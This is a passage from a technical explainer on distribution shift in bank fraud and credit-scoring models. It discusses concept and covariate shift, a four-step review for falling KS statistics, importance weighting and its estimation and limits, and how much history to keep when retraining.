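In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the same decomposition to five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models in one place or year and tested them in another. The table gives their selected examples for XGBoost models.

| Prediction and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
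|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Length of taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older people (artificial shift) | 11.2 | 0% |

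Concept shift caused most of the drop in the majority of the 169 pairs that lost more than eight points of accuracy. The paper gives this majority as 80% in its introduction but 87.2% in its results section. According to the results section, concept shift caused over 60% of the drop in 70.2% of the pairs.

The number 169 seems to be wrong here. It is the number of pairs in the six natural settings before any selection by size, and at least one of those pairs lost only 6.4 points. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2% or 70.2%. But 41 and 33 out of 47 match those percentages, so perhaps only 47 pairs had large drops.

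The general finding still holds despite the discrepancy, but it may be based on much less data than the paper suggests. If the percentages in the results section are right, concept shift accounted for between 50% and 60% of the drop for 17% of the pairs. A different way of splitting the drop could bring concept shift's share below half for some of these pairs.

A 2025 revision by Liu and colleagues covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. It again finds that concept shift is the most common type, but its abstract gives no new percentage.

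The exception in the table matters most for a bank, which normally compares the same market at two points in time. Between 2010 and 2017, concept shift caused only 13% of a 6.4-point drop, or about 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues found covariate shift prominent only in comparisons over time. However, all of these comparisons come from one dataset on insurance coverage in New York, which compares three later years with 2010.

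A small concept-shift part doesn't prove that P(Y|X) stayed the same, because the method measures the effect on average error, and harm in one group can cancel an improvement in another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore proposes also searching for subgroups with large losses in accuracy. The analyst sets a minimum group size and a minimum loss in advance, so that the search ignores differences too small to matter. If the search finds such a group, it looks for the inputs whose shift best explains the loss.

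The cause also affects how a bank should choose between candidate models. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. Accuracy on the old data explained 75% of the variation in accuracy on the new data for the shift from 2010 to 2017 and 84% for the artificial age shift, but between 4% and 51% for the five shifts between places in the table. After a concept shift, the model that did best on old data may therefore be a poor choice.

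### When a missing variable looks like concept shift

Liu and colleagues conjecture that concept shift is common in tables of data because the tables leave out important variables. An image usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, but a census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. If C is a variable that the data do not record, then

P(Y|x) = Σ_c P(Y|x,c) × P(c|x)

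P(Y|x) can therefore change because P(c|x) changes, even when the risk for each combination of x and c stays the same.

In the earlier example of newcomers to online shopping, C is the customer's experience. Suppose 0.4% of €60 online orders by experienced shoppers are fraudulent, and 1.4% of those by newcomers. If newcomers make 10% of these orders, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 1.4% = 0.5%. If their share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 0.8%.

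If the bank adds experience as an input, this concept shift becomes a covariate shift, and old data on newcomers become useful again. The bank may be able to build this input from its records, for example by counting each card's earlier online payments. It needs the input for the old payments as well as the new ones, or it cannot learn how experience affects risk.

Removing inputs can reduce the accuracy lost to covariate shift but increase the accuracy lost to concept shift. Cai and colleagues examined a neural network for satellite images that was trained to make the internal features of old and new images look alike. This training reduced the loss from covariate shift in those features from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7, but the loss from concept shift rose from about zero to 5.3. Overall accuracy on the new images did not improve. A bank that deletes every input whose distribution has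 changed could have the same problem, because some of those inputs may explain why payments differ in risk.

Liu and colleagues tested their conjecture on the shift from California data to Puerto Rico data. They trained an income model on data from each place, weighted both datasets towards the shared mix, and used a shallow decision tree to find where the models disagreed most. The largest disagreements were about college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers added English proficiency from the census database as an input.

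Adding English proficiency as a variable shrank the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. This supports the conjecture, but it doesn't establish that language caused the difference in incomes. Low English proficiency is so common in Puerto Rico that the variable may partly have acted as a marker for living there. The same variable brought no significant improvement for models moved from California to South Dakota, so adding a variable that helps with one shift may not help with another.

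The decision tree can also guide the collection of labels. Adding 250 labelled people from the group where the models disagreed improved accuracy more than adding 250 people chosen at random from Puerto Rico. A fraud team could use the same approach to decide which payments to check first, but it would need some new labels beforehand to train the second model.

### From census records to card payments

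Nearly all of the evidence comes from comparing places. California and Puerto Rico differ in language, wages and industry, and the income dataset has only nine inputs to capture those differences. A bank that compares this month with last month has mostly the same customers, laws and shops. It also has each card's payment history, so fewer relevant variables may be missing. Both differences would make concept shift less common in payments than in the study.

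Fraud tends toward the opposite pattern because thieves change their methods when a bank blocks them, whereas people who fill in a census form are not trying to defeat an income classifier. The study also measures accuracy, which would barely change if a classifier lost its recall on fraud, because fraud is rare.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues report that concept shift was also more common across 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets. This larger study probably compares places too, since 7,650 is three times 51 × 50, the number of ordered pairs among 51 places. A similar decomposition of the 15 tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* would be more informative for lenders, because the tasks' subjects include finance.

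The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate for payments, and the true figure could be higher or lower. But the study gives good reason to check some new labels before assuming that covariate shift caused a drop in accuracy.

### A four-step review for credit scores

Lenders need to separate the same causes when a credit score stops distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. They often measure this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, here comparing the scores of borrowers who repaid with those of borrowers who did not. A higher value means better separation. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes four steps for a lender whose KS has fallen past a set limit, such as 20% below its old value:

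1. **Sampling noise.** Draw repeated random samples, with replacement, from the borrowers in each period, and recompute the percentage change in KS each time. Continue only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the limit.
2. **Product mix.** Set aside products that exist in only one period, and weight the old borrowers so that the remaining products have their new shares. Stop if the fall in KS is now within the limit.
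3. **Covariate shift.** Use a domain classifier to weight the old borrowers so that their other inputs also match the new ones. Stop if this brings the fall within the limit.
4. **Residual.** Treat any remaining breach as a fault in the model, and consider recalibrating it, reviewing its inputs or rebuilding it.

Changes in product mix are checked in a separate step because they often result from the lender's decisions. If a lender starts selling more loans through a channel where borrowers are hard to rank, KS can fall even though the score works as well as before within each channel. Wang suggests monitoring the channels separately and perhaps changing their approval thresholds. New products also need separate monitoring because they have no earlier KS to compare with.

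Wang tested the first three steps on simulated data and did not test the fourth. In one simulation, the shares of two products changed from 70:30 to 30:70, and KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. Adjusting the lender's old data to match the new product shares left a fall of only 1.5%, so the review correctly stopped at product mix.

In another simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Weighting the old borrowers to match the new inputs gave a KS of 20.7%, correctly attributing the drop to covariate shift. When Wang instead weakened the score's relationship to repayment and left the inputs unchanged, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Weighting the old borrowers gave a KS of 75.4%, so covariate shift explained none of the drop.

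The last simulation also shows that a domain classifier can signal a shift when there is none. The old and new inputs had identical distributions, so the area under the classifier's ROC curve should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.644. Wang calls this close to uninformative, but it would have exceeded the alarm limit of 0.6 in Singh's experiment. The classifier may have learned chance differences between the samples, which is likely if Wang scored it on the same cases used to train it.

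The stopping rules can also lead reviewers to miss a real fault. Suppose KS falls from 50% to 33%, a relative drop of 34%, and weighting the old borrowers to match the new product mix gives a KS of 41%. The remaining fall, from 41% to 33%, is 19.5%, just within a limit of 20%. The reviewers therefore stop and attribute the drop to the product mix, although the score has lost almost a fifth of its separating power for other reasons.

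Small samples cause a similar problem. With few defaults, the confidence interval might run from a 45% fall to a 5% rise. Wang's table of decisions has no row for an interval this wide, and by the accompanying text it would count as insufficient evidence of any deterioration. But a fall of 45% is still possible, so the sensible response is to collect more data.

Covariate shift can lower accuracy because the new borrowers are harder for any model to rank, or because the old model is too simple for them. The lender can find out which by fitting a new model to the reweighted data and testing it on recent borrowers. The part of the drop not attributed to covariate shift may come from missing variables, data faults or errors in the weights, as well as from a true change in how borrowers behave.

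Wang presents the procedure as a way to meet SR 11-7, the 2011 US supervisory guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which Wang also cites.

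The new guidance still describes monitoring for changes in products, clients and market conditions, and still lists adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses if a model no longer performs as expected. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. A later OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) confirms that the guidance's principles apply to models other than generative AI and AI agents, which would include an ordinary credit score. A lender can use Wang's procedure as good practice, but US supervisors do not require it.

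## Reweighting old data to match new users

Importance weights can also improve the classifier itself. The bank refits it on the old labelled payments, weighting each one so that the old data resemble the new mix. This requires no new labels, so the bank can do it as soon as it has a sample of the new inputs.

### Why weighting works

A learning algorithm looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss on its training data. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), is the penalty for giving the score f(x) to a case whose label is y. The bank wants a low expected loss on new payments:

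E_new[ℓ] = Σₓ Σ_y p_new(x) P_new(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

If P(Y|X) has not changed, the old label probabilities can replace the new ones. Multiplying and dividing by p_old(x) then gives

E_new[ℓ] = Σₓ Σ_y p_old(x) P_old(y|x) × [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y) = E_old[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

So the expected loss on new payments equals the weighted expected loss on old ones. The bank trains the classifier to minimise the sample version:

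(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Common programs for boosted trees accept a weight for each case, so this usually means changing one setting.

The first of the derivation's two conditions is that P(Y|X) is the same in both periods. If the fraud rate for online payments has doubled since the training data were collected, giving old online payments more weight makes the classifier fit the outdated rate more closely.

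The second condition is overlap, which means p_old(x) must be above zero wherever p_new(x) is. If a tenth of new payments use a method that did not exist before, the weighted loss covers only the other nine tenths. A quick check is to average the weights over the old payments. The average should be close to 1, and in this example it would be 0.9.

Lenders can use the same idea to correct for the applicants they turned down. Kimura and Hino give the weight for data that have passed through a selection step, which for a lender is

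w(x) = P(approved) / P(approved | x)

Suppose half of all applicants are employees and half are self-employed, and the lender approved 80% of the employees and 20% of the self-employed. The overall approval rate is 50%, so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for employees and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the self-employed. The correction is valid only if approval depended on the recorded inputs and on nothing else related to repayment. It can't help with a group that the lender always rejected.

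### Estimating the weights

When the mix of in-store and online payments moves from 80:20 to 50:50, the bank can calculate the weights by counting. With hundreds of inputs, almost every payment is unique and counting fails. A domain classifier gets around this. If d(x) is its estimated probability that a payment with inputs x is new, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = n_new p_new(x) / (n_old p_old(x))

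where n_old and n_new are the sizes of the two samples. Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (n_old / n_new) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

Here is the calculation for 100,000 old and 50,000 new payments:

| | Old payments | New payments | d(x) | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-store | 80,000 | 25,000 | 0.238 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |
| Online | 20,000 | 25,000 | 0.556 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

At Uber, Pan and colleagues used the odds as weights without correcting for sample size. This multiplies every weight by the same constant, so the same classifier still has the lowest weighted loss. But many algorithms add a complexity penalty to the loss. In the table, leaving out the correction would halve every weight, doubling the penalty's relative strength.

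Using d(x) itself as the weight is a bigger change. An online payment would then count 2.3 times as much as an in-store one instead of four times, and the weighted data would be 37% online instead of 50%.

The domain classifier has to be well calibrated, especially at extreme probabilities. A probability of 0.99 gives odds of 99, and 0.999 gives odds of 999. A flexible classifier can memorise which period its training cases came from and produce extreme probabilities that the data don't justify. Pan and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data into five parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

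Kernel mean matching is one method that fits the weights without a domain classifier. It takes a very large set of functions of the inputs and chooses weights that make each function's weighted average over the old data agree with its average over the new data. Matching only the average payment amount would not be enough, because very different mixes of payments can have the same average.

Direct density-ratio fitting looks for a function r(x) that is close to w(x). Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared difference between the two over the old data. The bank does not know w(x), but E_old[r(X) w(X)] equals E_new[r(X)] by the weighting identity, so the squared difference becomes

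E_old[r(X)²] − 2 E_new[r(X)] + constant

The bank can calculate both averages from its samples. A related method, KLIEP, chooses r(x) so that r(x) p_old(x) is as close as possible to p_new(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Kimura and Hino warn that estimates of the ratio become much less accurate when old and new data differ greatly. One response is to create a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio for each small step, and multiply the results.

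### How much data is left

Weighted data contain less information than the same number of equally weighted cases, because a few heavy cases can dominate. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. If one case has all the weight, it is 1. For 100,000 old payments, 80% of them in-store,

n_eff = 100,000² / (80,000 × 0.625² + 20,000 × 2.5²) = 64,000

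A loss of a third of the data is modest. But if only 1% of the old payments were online, the online weight would be 50/1 = 50 and the in-store weight 50/99 = 0.505. The effective sample size would be only about 3,960, because 1,000 payments would carry half of the total weight.

The effective sample size is even smaller for frauds alone. At fraud rates of 0.5% online and 0.05% in-store, the 100,000 payments would contain about 5 online and 50 in-store frauds. Applying the formula to these frauds gives an effective sample size of six. One more online fraud would raise the estimated online fraud rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. A bank should therefore calculate the effective sample size for frauds as well as for all payments.

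*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) adapts a theorem that limits how far a weighted model's true error on new data can exceed its weighted training error. The limit is proportional to 1/√(n_eff/n), where n_eff is the effective sample size and n is the actual one. An effective size of 3,960 out of 100,000 therefore makes the limit about five times as large as it would be without a shift. The theorem assumes that the weights are exactly right, which in practice they are not.

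They also prove that adding inputs to the weights can never raise the effective share of the data in a large sample, and often lowers it. Suppose a bank has ten independent inputs, each of which has shifted enough to leave an effective 64% of the data when weighted alone. Weighting by all ten leaves 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.15%, which is roughly 1,150 out of 100,000 payments.

Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend reducing the number of inputs before weighting. The safest inputs to leave out of the weights are those that differ between periods but are unrelated to fraud, such as a payment app's version number. Leaving out an input that affects fraud is risky because the weighted data would still have the wrong mix of that input's values.

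### Limiting the largest weights

A bank can also accept an imperfect match in return for more usable data. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. Another option is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives equal weights and 1 gives full importance weights. A third, which Kimura and Hino describe as more stable to compute, is the relative weight:

p_new(x) / [(1 − λ) p_old(x) + λ p_new(x)]

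This can never exceed 1/λ. The table applies each method to the harder example, in which online payments rise from 1% to 50%.

| Weights | In-store weight | Online weight | Online share after weighting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Power, λ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.07 | 9% | 59,950 |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 8.47 | 14% | 37,390 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.51 | 10 | 17% | 28,740 |
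| Full | 0.51 | 50 | 50% | 3,960 |

All three compromises gain stability by leaving the reweighted data well short of the new mix. If the classifier is too simple for the true relationship, it will still give too much weight to in-store payments and too little to online ones. Gogolashvili and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with a cap suited to the problem, clipped weights can make a kernel model approach its best fit faster than exact weights do.

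The domain classifier's raw probability d(x), which earlier seemed a mistake to use as a weight, is a relative weight multiplied by a constant. The λ in that relative weight is the share of new cases in the combined sample. Someone who uses d(x) as a weight therefore unknowingly chooses a degree of stabilisation that changes with the number of new cases collected.

### Weighted cross-validation

The bank still has to choose λ or the cap, along with the classifier's other settings. Ordinary cross-validation trains the classifier on most of the old data and measures the loss on the part left out. This favours the settings that work best on the old mix. Importance-weighted cross-validation corrects the measurement:

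1. Split the old labelled data into, say, five parts.
2. For each candidate setting, such as λ = 0, 0.5 or 1, train on four parts and calculate the loss for every case in the fifth.
3. Multiply each of these losses by the full weight w(x), whatever λ was used in training.
4. Repeat for the other parts, and choose the setting with the lowest weighted average.

The classifier was not trained on the cases in the fifth part, so the weighting identity applies to them. The weighted average is then an almost unbiased estimate of the loss on new payments, if the weights are right and both conditions hold. Including λ = 0 among the candidates lets the bank check whether to weight at all.

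An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. In the harder example, each of the five parts contains about 200 online payments and one online fraud, which counts 50 times. The choice between settings could depend on whether the classifier catches that one fraud. Clipping the weights in step 3 would make the scores steadier but also move them back towards the old mix.

Weighted cross-validation also can't detect concept shift. It uses only old labels, so if P(Y|X) has changed, it will select the best setting for the old P(Y|X).

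### When the model can already fit the truth

Shimodaira's result, described earlier, was that equal weights are best for a correctly specified model as the sample grows. It compared only different ways of weighting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger version for a wide class of models. Once the sample is large enough, no algorithm of any kind can beat ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Apart from logarithmic factors, the extra loss on new data is proportional to

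Tr(I_new I_old⁻¹) / n

I_old and I_new are the Fisher information matrices for the two mixes. They measure how precisely data from each mix would determine the model's parameters. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For a model with a separate fraud rate for each channel, the trace is the sum of the two weights. It is 2 without a shift, 3.125 when the old mix is 80:20 and 50.5 when it is 99:1. The extra loss in the last case is about 25 times what it would be without a shift. Weighting can't reduce this extra loss, because counting every online payment 50 times doesn't change the estimated online fraud rate.

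For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues find that the weighted version is the best possible in certain worst cases, as long as the weights have an upper limit. They argue that the large models now in use are close to correctly specified, so the unweighted result should usually apply to them. However, Gogolashvili and colleagues find that flexible models can still be misspecified, which is a reason for caution about this argument.

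Results for penalised flexible models fall in between. Ge and colleagues cite work by Ma and others on kernel ridge regression, which penalises complicated curves. If the weights are bounded, the unweighted method with a well-chosen penalty is the best possible. If the weights are unbounded but the average of their squares is finite, clipped weights achieve the best possible rate and the unweighted method can do worse.

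Most fraud models are probably in this middle group. Boosted trees can represent almost any relationship, but developers restrict the depth and number of trees to prevent overfitting. These restrictions force a tradeoff between accuracy on common payments and accuracy on rare ones, and weights affect that tradeoff.

Some of the newest models for tables of data cannot use weights. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses models such as TabPFN-3.5, which developers train once on many simulated datasets. The model then takes a bank's labelled cases as context and classifies new ones without further fitting. An experimental interface for weights exists, but by mid-November 2026 no released version of TabPFN supported it.

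Xia and colleagues changed the model so that each labelled case influences a prediction in proportion to its weight, then trained it further for about half an hour on one graphics processor. The resulting model, WeightedPFN, performed strongly on missing-data problems built from 156 real classification datasets. Those problems use the same kind of weight as the lender's correction for rejected applicants, but they don't include customers whose habits changed over time.

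### Deep networks that ignore the weights

Large neural networks trained on weighted examples can behave as if the examples were unweighted. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and recorded how many test images each network labelled as dogs.

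Early in training, the weights on the training examples had a large effect, but it had almost disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of 17 models trained with different weights agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weights but different random seeds. Changing the weights therefore made no more difference than changing the seed. Byrd and Lipton got similar results with a language model that classified sentence pairs by whether they had the same meaning.

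This happens because these networks eventually classify every training example correctly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can then fall further only if the network becomes more confident, and the examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to dominate the loss. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, training moves towards the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and extra copies in the same place do not move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of the effect.

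L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the importance weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result unsatisfactory because the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty chosen for other reasons.

Unlike weighting, training on fewer images of one class did change the networks' predictions, and weights meant to cancel the resulting imbalance did not cancel it. A bank with a large network could therefore discard some in-store payments instead of giving them less weight. In the 80:20 example, keeping 20,000 payments from each channel leaves 40,000, compared with an effective sample size of 64,000 under weighting.

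Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the weights lose their effect because of the loss function. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially with a correctly classified example's distance from the decision boundary, so distant examples soon have little influence on training, even if their weights are large. A loss that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/distance, preserves their influence. On photographs of cats and dogs and of celebrities' faces, networks trained with such a loss responded to the weights, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

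Wang and colleagues got their best results by raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2, which makes them more extreme. The usual advice is to choose a power below 1, because ordinary models respond too strongly to a few heavily weighted cases. The larger powers address a different problem, which is that these networks hardly respond to the weights at all. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that stopping training early makes the weights more useful with either loss.

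None of these image experiments is a clean test of covariate shift. Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by their label, and Wang and colleagues did so in one experiment and used groups defined partly by the label in the other. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, tested weights based on the inputs in a task of separating animals from vehicles, changing the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks. All three methods, including training with no shift, had a validation accuracy of about 50%. That is no better than guessing on an easy task, so the experiment probably had a fault and is weak evidence about weighting.

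Fraud data also differ from photographs in that a theft and a genuine purchase can have identical inputs. No network can then classify both correctly, and the argument about boundaries does not apply. But with hundreds of detailed inputs, few payments are identical. When Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of the images, the networks memorised the wrong labels and the weights still had no effect. A bank that trains a large network should check whether changing the weights changes the network's scores, and use the weighted loss on held-out payments to decide when to stop training.

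### Averaging over exponents

In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (August 2026), Zhang, Xie and Zhang avoid choosing a single λ. They fit a linear regression for each of 11 exponents from 0 to 1 and average the predictions. They set each model's contribution by minimising the sum of two terms. The first grows as the average moves away from the fully weighted model, which has the least bias, and the second penalises variance.

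If the linear model is misspecified, the result provably ends up as good as the best possible average of the 11. If the model is correctly specified, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the average towards equal weights. The method therefore adapts to whether the model is correctly specified, which the user usually does not know.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on US birth records. They trained on small samples from 2016 to predict babies' weights in 2024, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the average difference between each method's squared error and that of the best method in the same repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

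| Method | 50 births | 200 births |
|---|---|---|
| Average over exponents | 1.031 | 0.051 |
| One exponent, chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.100 | 0.070 |
| No weighting | 1.117 | 0.088 |
| Clipped weights | 1.421 | 0.097 |
| Full weights | 1.423 | 0.099 |

Averaging did best, and full weighting did worse than no weighting. Clipping at the 90th percentile of the weights hardly helped. But with 200 births, the best and worst methods in the table differed by less than 0.0005 squared kilograms, and the natural variance of birth weight is several hundred times that.

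In their simulations of a misspecified model, leaving the data unweighted worked well when samples were small and outcomes noisy. Stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell, as expected if weighting reduces bias but increases variance. The method so far covers only linear models with squared error, so a bank could not apply it directly to a fraud classifier. The bank could still average the scores of a few classifiers trained with different exponents, but the theorems would not cover the result.

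### Tests on real customers and borrowers

Few published studies test weighting on real customer data, and none of those discussed here covers card fraud or customer churn. The two closest examples, one from lending and one from Uber, both used boosted trees and measured the area under the ROC curve.

| Data | Change in area from weighting |
|---|---|
| Uber riders, three later snapshots | +0.2 to +0.7 points |
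| Lending Club loans | −0.4 points |
| Six public competition datasets with shifts | −1.7 to −4.5 points |

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried reweighting on loan data in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*. They trained on 247,276 loans from January 2018 to June 2019 and tested on 29,409 from the following 15 months. Weighting the training loans to resemble the later ones lowered the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.7237 to 0.7202.

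This is weak evidence against importance weighting, for two reasons. Qian and colleagues used the domain classifier's raw probabilities as weights, which amounts to using relative weights with λ of about 0.11. They also dropped every loan without a final outcome, including the roughly three quarters of all loans that were still being repaid on schedule. The newest loans in the test had therefore ended unusually early, through default or early repayment. Loans that end early could easily have a different P(Y|X), which weighting can't correct.

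Qian and colleagues had more success when they trained on all the old loans with equal weights, but used only the loans most like the new ones to decide when to stop adding trees. This raised the area to 0.7327. However, that was the best result from 20 settings on the test loans themselves, so part of the gain may be luck.

At Uber, Pan and colleagues predicted which riders would start using another of the company's services. Weighting the old data raised the average area under the ROC curve over three later snapshots from 62.0% to 62.5%. Removing the features that best distinguished old data from new instead raised it to 64.2%. They also tested weighting on seven public datasets from a machine-learning competition. It made no difference on the one dataset without a shift and worsened results on the other six.

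They suggest that errors in the estimated weights added more variance than the weights removed bias. A likely reason is poor overlap between the old and new data. The area under the domain classifier's ROC curve was between 98% and 100% for the six datasets, 100% for the Uber data and 97% for the loans. When a classifier can separate old from new almost perfectly, few old cases resemble the new ones, and those few get nearly all the weight. Some of this separation may come from inputs that only reveal the date. For example, the loan data include the year of each borrower's first credit account, which gets later as time passes.

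Studies of other populations also give mixed results. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) tested four kinds of weights with three sets of inputs for predicting students' mathematics scores. One set left out two inputs that distinguished the populations well but did not help predict scores, in line with Maia Polo and Vicente's argument. The paper concludes that when the shift is moderate, the variance added by weighting outweighs the bias it removes, especially with a flexible tree-based model.

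*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) predicts votes from unrepresentative surveys, and found that the effect of relative weights depended on the classifier. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, improved the most. In one test, its F1, averaged over the possible votes, rose from 0.089 to 0.165, which is still very low.

The clearest success is Cai and colleagues' census experiment with too many young people, described earlier. They changed only how often they sampled each age group, so P(Y|X) stayed the same and every age group appeared in the old data, as the weighting identity requires.

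A bank can learn more from its own records than from these studies. It can choose a past shift, such as the move online in spring 2020, and calculate weights using only the inputs it had at the time. It then trains one classifier with equal weights and others with the calculated weights raised to the powers 0.5 and 1, and compares their recall at the usual number of alerts once the labels are available. To avoid the problem with the loan study's best result, it should choose the exponent on one past shift and test it on another.

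## Choosing the data, labels and method for retraining

Once labels from the new period arrive, the bank can retrain on newer payments instead of relying on reweighted old ones. It has to decide how much history to keep, whether to train a new model or update the old one, and which labels to trust.

### How much history to keep

A long history gives more precise estimates, as long as P(Y|X) has stayed the same. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments of a particular kind each month and 0.5% of them are fraudulent. One month of data gives an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, and twelve months of data reduce the error to 0.02 points. But if the true rate doubles to 1% and the bank retrains a month later, the twelve-month estimate will be only about 0.54%, because eleven of the months predate the change.

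Under covariate shift the old labels are still right, so discarding old payments makes the model's estimates less precise and gains little. If the model is too simple to capture the true relationship, the bank can give the old payments importance weights. Training on old payments becomes harmful when P(Y|X) has changed.

In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained boosted trees on small datasets that change over time, using either the whole history or only the last period before the test. The table shows the area under the ROC curve in later periods for two of the programs.

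| Program and data | Whole history | Whole history, with the period as an input | Last period only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, 8 synthetic datasets | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.684 |
| CatBoost, 10 real datasets | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.752 |
| LightGBM, 8 synthetic datasets | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.662 |
| LightGBM, 10 real datasets | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.706 |

On the synthetic datasets, which have stronger shifts on average, training on the last period alone worked better than training on the whole history. On the real datasets, dropping the older periods lowered performance by four to seven points. The drop would probably be smaller for a bank with millions of payments a week, because even its last period would contain many examples.

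There are four common ways to combine old and new data:

| Method | What the bank does | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Retrains on the latest weeks or months only | A lasting change | Loses rare cases and past seasons |
| Expanding window | Retrains on everything so far | A passing change, or none in P(Y\|X) | Adapts slowly to a lasting change |
| Ensemble of past models | Trains one model per period and combines their scores | A recurring change | Outdated models can outvote the newest one |
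| Incremental updates | Continues training the current model on each new batch | A gradual, lasting change | Can lose old patterns and follow passing ones |

Some of the change in behaviour in spring 2020 was temporary. A model trained on four weeks of lockdown would have been out of date when the shops reopened. An expanding window dilutes such a period with older data, and a bank that has kept its previous model can return to it. Nobody knows at the time whether a change will last, so one hedge is to run a short-window and a long-window model together and give more weight to whichever has done better on the latest labels.

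If a change recurs, the training window should cover at least one full cycle. A three-month window ending in early December, for example, contains no data from the previous Christmas. For weekly cycles, it can help to give the classifier the type of day as an input, such as weekday or weekend, but only if the training data include each type.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a sliding window loses when an old pattern returns (*Recall or Relearn?*, 2026). They used TabPFN, one of the pretrained models discussed earlier, and changed only the labelled examples they gave it. On three artificial data streams, accuracy just after the pattern returned was between 17% and 51% with a sliding window, and at least 99% with stored examples of that pattern.

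That comparison overstates the benefit of the stored examples because it leaves out a simpler remedy. Emptying the window whenever a drift detector raised an alarm gave 81% to 88%, since about 200 new examples were enough to relearn these patterns. In other tests, some patterns took 50 examples to relearn and others took more than 1,000. Fraud is probably slow to relearn because 1,000 payments contain only about two frauds.

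Each set of stored examples must also come from a single pattern. When Wu and colleagues split the history at the true points of change, using stored examples beat emptying the window by 3.1 percentage points, but when the splits were 200 cases off, it did 3.7 points worse. Examples from holidays are easier to separate than those from a fraud campaign because holidays have known dates. Wu and colleagues' method of combining stored examples with recent windows was more accurate than a plain window on 24 of 29 real streams, even though the points of change were unknown.

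### Starting afresh or updating the old model

When the bank retrains from scratch, it knows exactly what data the model was trained on. If a week of labels turns out to be wrong, the bank can delete that week's data and train again.

An incremental update adjusts the current model's parameters to fit the new batch. It is much faster than retraining from scratch, and the bank doesn't have to store years of sensitive payment data. However, the model then depends on every batch it has ever processed, so the effect of a week of bad data is hard to remove. Neural networks can also lose old patterns as they fit new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

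### Recent labels cover only the alerts

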